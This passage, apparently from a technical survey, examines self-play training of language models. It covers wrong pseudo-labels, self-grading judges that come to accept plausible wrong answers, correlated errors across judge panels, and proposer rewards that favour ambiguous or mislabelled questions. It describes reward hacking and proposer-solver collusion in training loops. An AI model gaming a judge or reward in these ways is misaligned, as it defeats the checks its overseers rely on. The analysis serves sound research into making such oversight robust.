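Training on the wrong labels is a more plausible cause of this pattern than harder questions or mistakes inherited from the shared base model. Chen and colleagues point out that harder questions might lower accuracy but wouldn't by themselves make the solver agree more often with the same wrong answer. Inherited mistakes are also unlikely to explain the increase, because the proposer and solver were most alike at the start, when false agreement was below half a percent.

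R-Zero probably starts with far more false agreement than Dr. Zero. When a wrong label passes R-Zero's filter, three to seven of every ten answers falsely agree with it. If 21% of labels were wrong in round one, as the GPT-4o check found, then between 6% and 15% of the label-answer pairs were false agreements. With 37% wrong in round three, between 11% and 26% were. The comparison with Dr. Zero is rough because the subjects and auditors differ, but a voting system may begin with about as much false agreement as Dr. Zero accumulated in three rounds.

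Dr. Zero's solvers got better at answering real questions. Their average scores on seven search benchmarks rose from 38.4% to 40.0% for the 4B model and from 40.9% to 42.8% for the 9B model. But shared label errors may have slowed their progress. The gains were several times larger with CrossFit, which has a solver trained on other documents score the proposer's questions, but only slightly larger with multi-sample verification, which has the same model recheck each label.

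The audit is a preprint, and its numbers depend on one automated auditor. The very low figures for round one suggest that GPT-6 Astra raised few false alarms, at least on the early questions, but they don't show how often it missed mistakes it shared with the other models. Because of the unresolved pairs, the true round-three rate for the 4B model could be between about 5% and 19%. Chen and colleagues don't estimate how much the audit figures would vary across repeated training runs, so the larger model's higher rate doesn't establish that the problem grows with size.

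### Labels that improved

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its system, EasyRL, starts with 20,000 existing mathematics problems. It trains first on 2,000 easy ones with reliable answers, then labels the 18,000 harder ones itself.

In EasyRL, the model answers each unlabelled problem twice. If the answers match, that answer becomes the label. If they differ, the model looks at both and either chooses one or solves the problem again. EasyRL accepts some of these reconsidered answers and leaves the other problems for later rounds. Each round trains on the newly labelled problems together with the original 2,000.

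From the first round to the third, label accuracy across all 18,000 problems rose from 41.1% to 46.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 31.9% to 38.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family, and from 17.7% to 25.3% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Average scores on mathematics benchmarks also rose. The 7B model finished at 50.6%, compared with 49.5% when it was trained on reliable answers to every problem. That lead is fragile because nearly all of the model's four-point gain in the last round came from six more correct answers on two small tests, AIME24 and AMC23.

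These results conflict with R-Zero's less than they seem to, because in both systems the model improved on a fixed set of problems while its labels for new training material became less reliable. EasyRL's rising accuracy comes from labelling the same problems again in each round. On the harder problems left for later rounds, the 7B model's label accuracy was 29% in the second round and 14% in the third. In R-Zero, accuracy on the first-round questions rose from 48% for the untrained model to 61% for the solver after three rounds, even as the labels on new questions got worse.

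EasyRL keeps its 2,000 reliable answers in the training set throughout. In the third round, the 1.5B model trained on them alongside 2,284 problems it had labelled itself. Even if only 14% of its own labels were right, more than half of the labels in the whole set were right. This may be why the model's average benchmark score levelled off instead of collapsing. It was 40.3% after three rounds, 40.4% after four and 39.5% after five. Yu and colleagues suggest that accumulated label noise caused the slight decline.

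The two systems also select problems differently. EasyRL starts with problems on which the model agrees with itself, whereas R-Zero keeps only problems with closer votes, where the label is more likely to be wrong. The contrast is only partial, because more than half of the 7B model's first-round labels in EasyRL came from reconsidering two different answers. Selection seems to matter. When Yu and colleagues replaced it with unsupervised training on the unlabelled problems, the average score fell by 5.3 points for the 1.5B model and 3.9 for the 7B model. Leaving out the initial training on easy problems lowered the scores by 2.0 and 3.5 points, respectively.

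EasyRL's 7B model began with 41% of its labels correct, compared with 79% for R-Zero by the GPT-4o check, so a higher starting accuracy doesn't explain EasyRL's success, although the two were measured on different problems. Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether voting will work, because voting needs the correct answer to be the most common one on each question. A model that is usually wrong can still learn from the questions where its most common answer is correct, provided its mistakes on the other questions aren't all biased in the same direction.

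EasyRL also has no proposer, so its problems can't shift towards those where the solver's mistakes earn a reward, and it avoids collusion as defined here. Its results show that a model can improve with the help of its own imperfect labels. They don't show whether 2,000 reliable answers would keep a loop stable if a proposer adapted to the solver.

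## Judges that accept what looks right

A loop doesn't need labels if a judge reads each answer and decides whether to accept it. The solver can then earn reward for any wrong answer the judge accepts, whereas with labels a wrong answer has to match a wrong label. Judges are most useful for essays and advice, where a vote is impossible, but the clearest measurements of their mistakes come from grade-school arithmetic, where correct answers are easy to look up.

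### A model that grades its own arithmetic

Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and then scored them itself from 0 to 1. When it scored an answer, its input contained the question, the final answer and a short explanation, but no reference answer. Answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as accepted. Zhou paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question and trained the model on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other.

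These models solve most GSM8K problems when they can reason at length. Zhou switched off their thinking mode and required a brief answer in a fixed format. This cut the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy to about 21%, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept.

Training raised the judge's acceptance rate from 71.6% to 93.8% on the 1,319 test questions, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a longer, five-round version, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy barely changed.

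The judge was a poor grader before any training. It accepted 65% of wrong answers, even though it had been instructed to solve each problem independently when it had no answer key. Acceptance exceeded accuracy by 51 points at the start and by 74 points at the end, so roughly two-thirds of the final gap comes from the judge's original leniency, and training added the rest.

To test whether the answers had become more convincing or the judge more lenient, Zhou had a fixed copy of the original judge grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 44% to 93%. Since the judge was the same, the increase must have come from changes in the answers. The later wrong answers that it accepted were tidy, with mistakes in the arithmetic. They were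 also shorter on average than the earlier ones it accepted, so the model had not simply learned to pad its explanations.

A further experiment, the oracle control, used the same training method and data, but the preferred answers were those that matched the reference. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy moved by less than one. With the judge's preferences, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. This is good evidence that the judge's reward caused the inflation and DPO alone did not. Flat accuracy is a poor measure of how much harm the judge did, because even perfect grading raised accuracy by only three points in this setting.

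The effect doesn't appear every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. In the three affected runs, the answers became longer and the share that hit the length limit went from 14% to at least 40%, so Gemma seems to have learned a different way to get its answers accepted. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, so training had fewer accepted mistakes to reinforce.

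### Why accuracy limits the damage

The judge-truth gap depends on how many wrong answers there are to accept. It is acceptance minus accuracy, so the right answers that the judge accepts cancel out. What remains is the wrong answers it accepts minus the right ones it refuses:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. For the untrained 4B model, the gap is 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. The gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. The table compares that ceiling, calculated from the accuracy before training, with what Zhou observed. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

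| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9 | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6 |
| 8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0 |
| 4B, ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 | – |

With ordinary reasoning, the gap nearly disappeared because few wrong answers remained, though the judge still accepted more than half of them. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones. The step-by-step result comes from a single run.

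Reasoning may mostly solve the problem for a fixed set of questions, but in self-play the proposer chooses the questions. A frontier reward such as R-Zero's is highest when the solver succeeds about half the time. If the proposer does hold accuracy near 50%, the ceiling on the gap stays near 50 points however capable the solver becomes. The solver's error rate on the questions it receives matters more than how hard they look to people, so they don't need to come from a famously hard benchmark. On difficult competition problems, Qwen3-4B with ordinary reasoning was right 64% of the time, and the gap was only about 9 points before training.

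### Why a panel of judges was not enough

An obvious remedy is to use several judges from different companies and accept an answer only if all of them accept it. Zhou tested this by having other models, which had taken no part in training, grade the 4B model's wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
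|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

Although the answers had adapted to one judge, every other judge also accepted more of them. The panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run, the mildest of the three, and 65% on average across the three runs.

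If the three judges had made unrelated mistakes, the panel would have accepted 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% after, based on multiplying their individual error rates. It actually accepted 44% and 55%. Shared mistakes therefore nearly doubled the panel's error rate before training. After training, the bigger problem was that two of the three judges accepted almost everything, so independent judges with the same error rates would have done little better.

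When Zhou trained against the panel, rewarding only answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that played no part in the reward rose from 56% to 85%, while true accuracy did not change.

Zhou explains this with a simple model. Suppose that every wrong answer has some level of plausibility, s, and that judge i accepts it with probability q_i(s), which never falls as s rises. Suppose also that once s is fixed, the judges decide independently. The share of wrong answers that all three accept is then the average of the product of their probabilities, and a standard inequality says that

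average of q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s) ≥ (average of q₁) × (average of q₂) × (average of q₃)

In an invented example, a panel of three judges passes an answer only when all three accept it. Half the wrong answers are slick, and each judge accepts those 90% of the time. The other half are clumsy, and each judge accepts those 10% of the time. Each judge therefore accepts half of the wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of the wrong answers. The actual figure is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5%, because the same slick answers tend to get past all three judges. If training raises the slick share of wrong answers to 90%, the panel passes about 66% of them. The same reasoning applies to majority votes and to any other rule under which an extra acceptance can never turn a pass into a failure.

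The argument depends heavily on the assumption that one kind of plausibility moves every judge in the same direction. It would fail if one judge reran the calculation while the others looked at the layout, because a polished layout wouldn't make the first judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. Zhou's data fit the assumption only loosely. The Llama judge's acceptance rate rose by 9 points while that of the model's own judge rose by 25, so some of the effect of training was specific to certain judges. The inequality also sets only a minimum for the panel's error. For three judges that each accept 5% of wrong answers, that minimum is near 0.01%, and the argument doesn't show that their actual error must be large.

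### How often different models make the same mistake

Larger surveys suggest that shared mistakes are common beyond this experiment. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Picking wrong options at random would have produced 33% and 13% agreement. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of highly accurate models with nothing obvious in common.

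Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Their measure of similarity, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would show. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was actually ahead, with 51% to the Qwen model's 41%. Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on weaker models' labels, and the strong models gained more when the two were less alike. Using a near-copy of the solver as its judge may therefore have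 two costs, since the judge is too generous and has less to teach.

A panel's loss of independence can be put as a number. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that were deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The formula gives 2.2 votes for those nine judges, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could take it past 2.6. When all nine agreed they were right 91% of the time, where independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The best single judge did as well as the panel or better, and cleverer ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of what the panel lost through dependence.

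*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a specialised subject. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

Stronger judges don't necessarily help with this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a group of leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but this didn't make up for the weaker models' lower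 accuracy. On that benchmark, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

Some of this correlation may come from faulty answer keys. When the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong, which counts as a shared error. This matters most for the best models, which make few real errors. If 4% of the reference labels were wrong, and two judges otherwise erred independently 4% of the time, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation in their main group of judges, but that group was much less accurate than the leading models. The evidence that strong models share most of their remaining errors is therefore weaker than the evidence that panels have fewer independent votes than members.

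### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge could solve most of the problems it graded badly. It was right 93% of the time when it could not see the candidate answer. Seeing the answer seems to have biased the judge towards accepting it, an effect Zhou calls anchoring.

Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject when unsure did not remove this effect. It still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then had the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, which it could still see, and the candidate passed only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% on the 128-question subset. A Llama-3.1-8B judge improved similarly, to a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

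The improvement arises because a judge that reaches its own answer independently can accept a wrong candidate only by making exactly the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions, about 7% here. Designers can use this limit as a test. A judge that accepts 72% of wrong answers but gets only 7% of the questions wrong when working alone cannot be checking independently, even if it says it is. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the order of the steps, because the new procedure also prevents the judge from accepting an answer that differs from its own.

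Zhou also used a version of the judge that hides the candidate answer entirely as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflation, but the solver's accuracy at arithmetic stayed about the same.

This remedy may help less in ordinary self-play. The solver in these experiments was right about 20% of the time because it could not reason at length, while the judge, built from the same model, was right 93% of the time. In the Gemma replication, the original judge had 256 tokens (short pieces of text) for its verdict, while the replacement, a Qwen model, had 2,048 and could reason. Few designers would stop their solver from reasoning at length. Without that restriction, the judge would not have this advantage over the solver, and it would often be wrong on the same questions.

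The judge and solver might also get problems wrong in the same way. A solver that habitually answers 21 to the divisibility question in the previous section would also write down 21 when judging, and so accept that answer. Judging this way amounts to making a pseudo-label from one attempt, which has all the weaknesses of a vote without the averaging. Zhou acknowledges that the protection depends on the judge and solver making largely independent mistakes.

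Kim and colleagues effectively tested this case by grading each model against the judge's own multiple-choice answers. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, since a right answer gets no credit if the judge has the question wrong. A solver trained this way would eventually lose reward for surpassing its judge.

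Making a judge write its own solution before grading is useless or harmful when it can't solve the problem. Zhou showed this on programming tasks without any training, by generating 16 programs for each of 120 problems and choosing one the judge accepted. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate of the chosen programs exceeded their true pass rate by 59 percentage points. Making that judge write its own solution first widened the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same step narrowed an 8B judge's gap from 38 points to 23, and a 14B judge did no better than that. Even capable judges kept a large gap on code, where correct programs can look quite different and a judge can't simply compare final answers.

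Essays and advice are even harder to judge because there is no single answer for the judge to write down first. Zhou suggests a judge might commit to a scoring guide or a set of runnable tests instead, but leaves this to future work. An essay that follows the judge's guide could still be wrong in ways the guide doesn't cover.

### Frozen judges and their limits

Open-ended work is also where designers most want a judge and must decide whether to train it. Chu and colleagues favour training it, because a solver eventually learns all it can from a frozen judge. With GRPO, further training against a frozen judge may then make the solver worse. If the judge gives five good answers nearly equal scores, GRPO divides by their small spread, which magnifies tiny differences into full-sized advantages. The solver then learns from whatever produced those differences, which may be noise or a preference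 for a certain tone.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* used frozen graders throughout, including for the quality score that the researchers added after the solver drifted into answering in Python. That score has a maximum of seven points, none of which depends directly on whether the answer is true. Two are for the clarity of the question, and the rest are for an answer that is understandable, covers the request, is well organised and useful, and will probably please the user.

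In one of the paper's examples, the proposer asked for a small submarine that could dive to 100 metres. The solver wrote a confident design document that gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is about 11 times. The answer is clear, well organised and on topic, so it could score well on most of the guide despite this error.

The Python runs used a different reward model from the final experiments. With the earlier one, the paper reports, rising reward did not lead to better scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions on which GPT-4o compared the answers. Its replacement, Skywork, was much more reliable. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the better reward model, though the quality score did help in one experiment. That experiment started with a model already trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions. This model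 won 40.9% of its comparisons with the original model. Further self-play raised the win rate to 43.1% with the quality score and lowered it to 40.0% without it.

### One model in all three roles

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also trained the judge, using a single 3-billion-parameter model as proposer, solver and judge. The judge scores each answer for correctness and each question for clarity and solvability. Half of the solver's reward comes from the judge's score and half from using the right output format. The proposer's reward is the average of scores for the question's quality, its difficulty (1 minus the solver's average score) and its format. Only questions with a quality score of at least 0.7 enter the pool.

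The judge earns reward only for its format. It gets 1 for printing exactly one score between the required tags, whether the score is right or wrong. The proposer, solver and judge share weights, so every update to the proposer or solver also changes the judge in unintended ways.

Despite this, the best version of the model improved from an average of 55.3% to 59.9% across 22 benchmarks with reference answers. It began with 967 real questions, without their answers, while a version that began with 16 of the model's own questions reached 58.5%. When the researchers stopped training the judge, the best version's score fell by 2.6 points. This drop could occur even if the judge learns only how to print a number. According to the paper, unreadable scores made training fall back on neutral rewards, so a judge with better formatting provides more usable feedback even if its opinions are no better.

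Removing the quality filter had a larger effect, lowering performance by 3.7 points, so the judge must have recognised at least some bad questions. The steady growth of the question pool, which the paper also cites as a sign that quality remained high, is weak evidence. The judge decides which questions enter the pool, so a judge that gradually became more lenient would produce the same growth.

In this system, a high score for the solver lowers the proposer's difficulty reward. A judge that accepts convincing wrong answers therefore helps the solver but hurts the proposer, so it doesn't lead directly to collusion. The proposer could instead gain reward from questions on which the judge wrongly rejects good answers. A loop that combined a lenient judge with a frontier reward would be more vulnerable to collusion, because both roles could gain reward from a question on which the judge wrongly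 accepted about half of the answers.

### Ranking answers by how they were made

A judge that trained on its own scores would be going in a circle, and would mostly become more certain of its existing biases. This is why Chu and colleagues fix the order of each of J-Zero's training pairs before the judge sees it. Besides the pairs that rank the solver's answer above the proposer's, they use a second kind, for which the proposer splits a task into three to five smaller ones, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results. This combined answer ranks above the solver's single attempt. The judge then trains to minimise

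−log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other)

where σ is a function that converts the difference into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred answer already scores much higher, and large when the judge has the pair the wrong way round.

J-Zero's results are better than those of the other loops in this section. Qwen3-4B-Base improved in each of ten rounds, and its average rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. R-Zero, which the same researchers ran for comparison, peaked in its second round. With a frozen judge, J-Zero kept pace with the full version for three rounds, then levelled off at 52.7 and 16.4. Training the judge therefore accounted for about one-fifth of the gain on checkable tasks and two-fifths on open-ended ones.

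This escapes the circularity only if the solver's answer really is better than the proposer's. Chu and colleagues checked this by having Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different company, compare the pairs in both orders. The solver's answer won 87.9% of the comparisons in the first round and about 66% later. They attribute the drop to harder tasks, on which both roles do badly, rather than to unreliable pairs. That is plausible, but the judge still trains on the labels, and about a third of the later ones were wrong according to Claude's comparisons.

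The combined answers started much worse, winning only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round and fewer than half in each of the first three, before reaching 70% to 80%. Chu and colleagues conclude that the judge always had a usable signal, because one kind of pair was reliable early and the other kind late. But the judge trained on equal numbers of both, so only about 54% of its labels were right in the first round, barely better than chance. Chu and colleagues believe the frozen judge kept up for three rounds because the solver had not yet reached that judge's limit. Alternatively, the trained judge may have learned little of value until its labels improved.

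The training also remains indirectly circular. The solver learns to write whatever the judge scores highly, and the judge then learns that the solver's answers are better than the proposer's. If the solver has picked up a slick but empty style, these pairs train the judge to score that style even higher. The combined answers may counteract this, since the judge learns to rank them above the solver's ordinary answers.

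A separate test suggests that this didn't happen to any serious extent. On RM-Bench, where a judge chooses between answers of known quality, the trained judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. The gain came from pairs in which the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, whereas it should have fallen if the judge had been learning to reward polish.

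J-Zero's judge, however, started as a larger version of Skywork than the one Language Self-Play used, and it had already learned from a large collection of curated preferences. "Zero data" describes only the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that a loop could build a sound judge from its own output. Smaller starting judges still worked, and a 3B version of Skywork gave nearly the same overall result. A Llama solver benefited much less, gaining only 1.1 points overall.

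The open-ended scores also come from other language models, which chose between answers or graded them without a reference. Some of the large gains may therefore reflect answers that look better to models in general. The gains in mathematics are more reliable because those benchmarks have answer keys. On them, J-Zero's 4B solver averaged 51.2, compared with 48.4 for R-Zero and 44.3 before training.

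## Why a solve rate can misstate difficulty

R-Zero and Dr. Zero both give the proposer a frontier reward, which measures difficulty by the solve rate, the share of attempts that earn credit. A problem's difficulty for a given solver is the chance that the solver gets it wrong when the problem has one clear meaning and the answer key is right. Difficulty depends on the solver as much as on the problem, so it changes during training.

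A solve rate of one half means medium difficulty only if the question and its answer key are both sound. An ambiguous question can have the same rate because the solver reads it in two ways. A question with a wrong answer key can too, if half of the solver's attempts give the same wrong answer.

Guessing also makes a question look moderately difficult. Suppose a solver guesses at random on a yes-or-no question ten times. On average, the more common answer gets about 6.2 votes, and R-Zero's rule gives the proposer a reward of 0.75. The question has an 89% chance of entering the training set, and its label has a 50% chance of being right.

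Needless length, by contrast, does make a question harder, and the solve rate reflects this accurately. A solver that gets each step of a calculation right 98% of the time will finish a 34-step calculation correctly about half the time. But the solver may learn little more from it than from a two-step version.

### Why training needs problems in the middle

If each attempt earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2 and vanishes at 0 and 1. GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, so it needs some variation to learn from. A rewarded attempt gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and each of the others gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Ignoring the sign, the average size is

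2√(p(1 − p))

which is 1 at a solve rate of 0.5, 0.8 at 0.2 or 0.8, and 0.6 at 0.1 or 0.9. The decline is gentle until the rate gets close to either end.

Small groups of answers make very easy and very hard problems less useful for training. R-Zero's solver writes five answers to each training question. If each answer has a 10% chance of earning the reward, all five fail 59% of the time, and the solver learns nothing from the question because every answer gets the same reward. At a 50% chance, all five get the same reward only 6% of the time.

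The case for intermediate problems is therefore sound, but the variance is just as high when half of the attempts match a wrong label.

### Four rewards for the proposer

The table compares four rewards at the solve rates that five attempts can produce. It omits repetition penalties and format bonuses. R-Zero uses ten attempts, but its formula gives the same values at the same rates. R-Zero has no entry for zero matches because the answer that wins the vote always matches at least one attempt.

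| System | Reward | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R-Zero | 1 − 2\|p − 1/2\| | – | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 1 − p, but 0 if p is 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dr. Zero | (5 − k)/4 for k matches, but 0 if k is 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Plain failure reward | 1 − p | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

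Dr. Zero's reward is Absolute Zero's multiplied by 5/4. Both favour hard questions much more strongly than R-Zero's does. Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of "moderate difficulty" earn the most under Absolute Zero, but their formula gives the highest reward to tasks with the lowest solve rate above zero.

The formula and the description are closer than they look, because the proposer can't choose how a handful of attempts will turn out. A question that the solver rarely gets right usually produces no success at all, and earns nothing. If each of five attempts has a chance c of matching the label, the average reward under Dr. Zero's rule is

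(5/4) × [(1 − c) − (1 − c)⁵]

The proposer's expected reward is highest when c, the chance that the solver's answer matches the label, is about one third. With ten attempts, the best value of c falls to about 0.23. So the proposer's best strategy is to write questions that are fairly hard, or that have labels the solver matches only about a third of the time.

Dr. Zero's proposer earns the largest reward when exactly one of the solver's five attempts matches the question's label, but such labels are often wrong. In an invented example, one label in four is wrong, and the solver matches right labels in 70% of its attempts and wrong labels in 10%. Exactly one of five attempts then matches for about 3% of correctly labelled questions and 33% of mislabelled ones, so about 79% of the questions that earn the full reward are mislabelled. Mislabelled questions also earn slightly more on average,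 0.39 compared with 0.37 for correctly labelled ones. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the questions that earn the full reward would include more hard, correctly labelled ones than in this example, but a single match would still suggest that the label may be wrong.

Dr. Zero prompts the proposer to support the answer, and each step towards it, with passages from the documents, and gives no difficulty reward for a question with no correct attempts. *Dr. Zero* acknowledges that these measures "reduce, but do not eliminate" incorrect and ambiguous answers, and suggests that future rewards could also account for how ambiguous the answer is.

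### Three questions with the same reward

In this invented example, the solver makes ten attempts at each of three questions.

| Question | The solver's answers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| How many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 10? | 54 five times, and five different wrong answers | 54 |
| A family has two children, and one is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? | 1/3 five times and 1/2 five times | 1/3 |
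| A car drives to a town at 40 km/h and back at 60 km/h. What is its average speed? | 50 five times, 48 four times and 45 once | 50 |

The question about digits is sound and hard, and its label is right. The question about children has two readings. The answer is 1/3 if "one is a boy" means at least one, and 1/2 if it refers to a particular child. The label for the question about the car is wrong, because the car spends longer on the slower leg and so averages 48 km/h.

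Five attempts match the label in each case, so any rule based only on the solve rate scores the questions the same. Each question gets a reward of 1 under R-Zero's formula, 0.5 under Absolute Zero's or the plain failure reward, and 0.56 under Dr. Zero's formula with ten attempts. If the solver's answers split the same way in training, GRPO gives an advantage of +1 to every answer that matches the label and −1 to every other answer. The solver then learns to count digits correctly, to prefer one reading of an unclear sentence, and to replace a right answer about speed with a wrong one.

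All three questions also pass R-Zero's filter. The filter can catch a question so unclear that it gets ten different answers, but a question with two equally natural readings splits the answers five to five, which is in the middle of the permitted range.

The filter does help overall. Without it, the 4B model's average fell from 49.07 to 47.35 in mathematics and from 31.15 to 26.69 in general reasoning. (Huang and colleagues describe the second drop as more than 6 points, but the difference between these figures is 4.46.) The filter also removes easy questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from removing defective ones.

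A proposer that trains on such a reward can drift towards easy problems on which the solver appears uncertain. It can leave out a unit, fail to say whether a range includes its endpoints, or ask for a decimal without giving the number of places. The solver may then give different answers across attempts even if it fully understands the mathematics. As the solver improves, sound problems that challenge it become harder to write, while leaving out a unit stays just as easy. Defective questions therefore probably become a relatively easier way to earn the reward.

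The proposer can also drift towards problems that are unsolvable or make no sense. The plain failure reward encourages this most directly, since a question with no answer gets the maximum reward. Giving no reward when every attempt fails excludes most of these questions, but one can still be rewarded if an attempt matches its meaningless label by luck.

### Answers from before language models

Reinforcement learning researchers faced the problem of impossible tasks years earlier. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, solved it by making the proposer do each task first. The proposer, Alice, and the solver, Bob, take turns controlling the same body in a simulated environment. Alice performs some actions and stops, and Bob must then either undo what she did or repeat it from the original starting point.

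If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

Alice: γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob: −γ × t_B

where γ is a fixed scale. If Bob fails, t_B is the time remaining after Alice's turn. Suppose an episode lasts 30 steps and γ is 1. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob fails, his time is 25 and Alice earns 20. If she takes 12 steps and he fails, she earns only 6, and at 15 steps or more she earns nothing. Her best strategy is to find the simplest task that Bob can't do, which is likely to be only slightly beyond his ability.

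Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, in a simplified setting with finitely many states and predictable moves, the game can settle only once Bob has learned the fastest way between any two states. Until then, one of the players still has a reason to change. If Bob is slower than Alice on a task she sets, he can improve by taking the faster route. If he is slow on a task she doesn't set, she can earn a reward by setting it.

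This depends on an environment that Bob can reverse or reset. If Alice must set tasks for Bob to undo, she can earn a reward by walking through a one-way door, which Bob cannot reverse. The environment must also confirm that Alice reached the state she sets as a goal. A language model that writes a mathematics question and an answer has not shown that the answer is right. Running a program, as Absolute Zero does, is closer to Alice's demonstration.

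Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used a second solver instead. Their method, PAIRED, trains an adversary to design environments such as mazes. A protagonist and an antagonist both act in each environment, and the adversary earns the difference between their payoffs:

regret = antagonist's payoff − protagonist's payoff

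If a maze has no route to the goal, the protagonist and antagonist both fail and the adversary gets no reward. Its reward is highest when the antagonist solves the maze and the protagonist doesn't. The adversary is therefore rewarded for designing solvable environments that the protagonist hasn't yet mastered.

Regret could separate the three questions in the earlier example by giving a positive reward only to the sound one, the question about digits. Suppose a stronger solver answers that question correctly nine times in ten. The regret is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. If the stronger solver splits evenly between the two readings of the question about children, as the weaker solver does, the regret is zero. If it gives the correct speed of 48 nine times in ten and the wrong label of 50 once, the regret is 0.1 − 0.5, or −0.4.

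But this doesn't work if the stronger solver does better only because it matches the labels on flawed questions. If it always reads the question about children the way the label does, the ambiguous question scores 0.5. If it has trained on the same wrong labels, it may answer 50 every time, and the mislabelled question also scores 0.5. The *False Frontiers* audit of Dr. Zero found this weakness in an extra solver that had trained on the same labels. In PAIRED, the environment determines the payoffs, so there are no labels to get wrong.

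PAIRED's theory also assumes that the antagonist performs as well as possible in each environment. In practice, the antagonist only approximates this, so a solvable problem that neither agent solves earns no reward. A designer who wants to improve the best available language model may have no stronger model to use as an antagonist.

### Using disagreement between solvers

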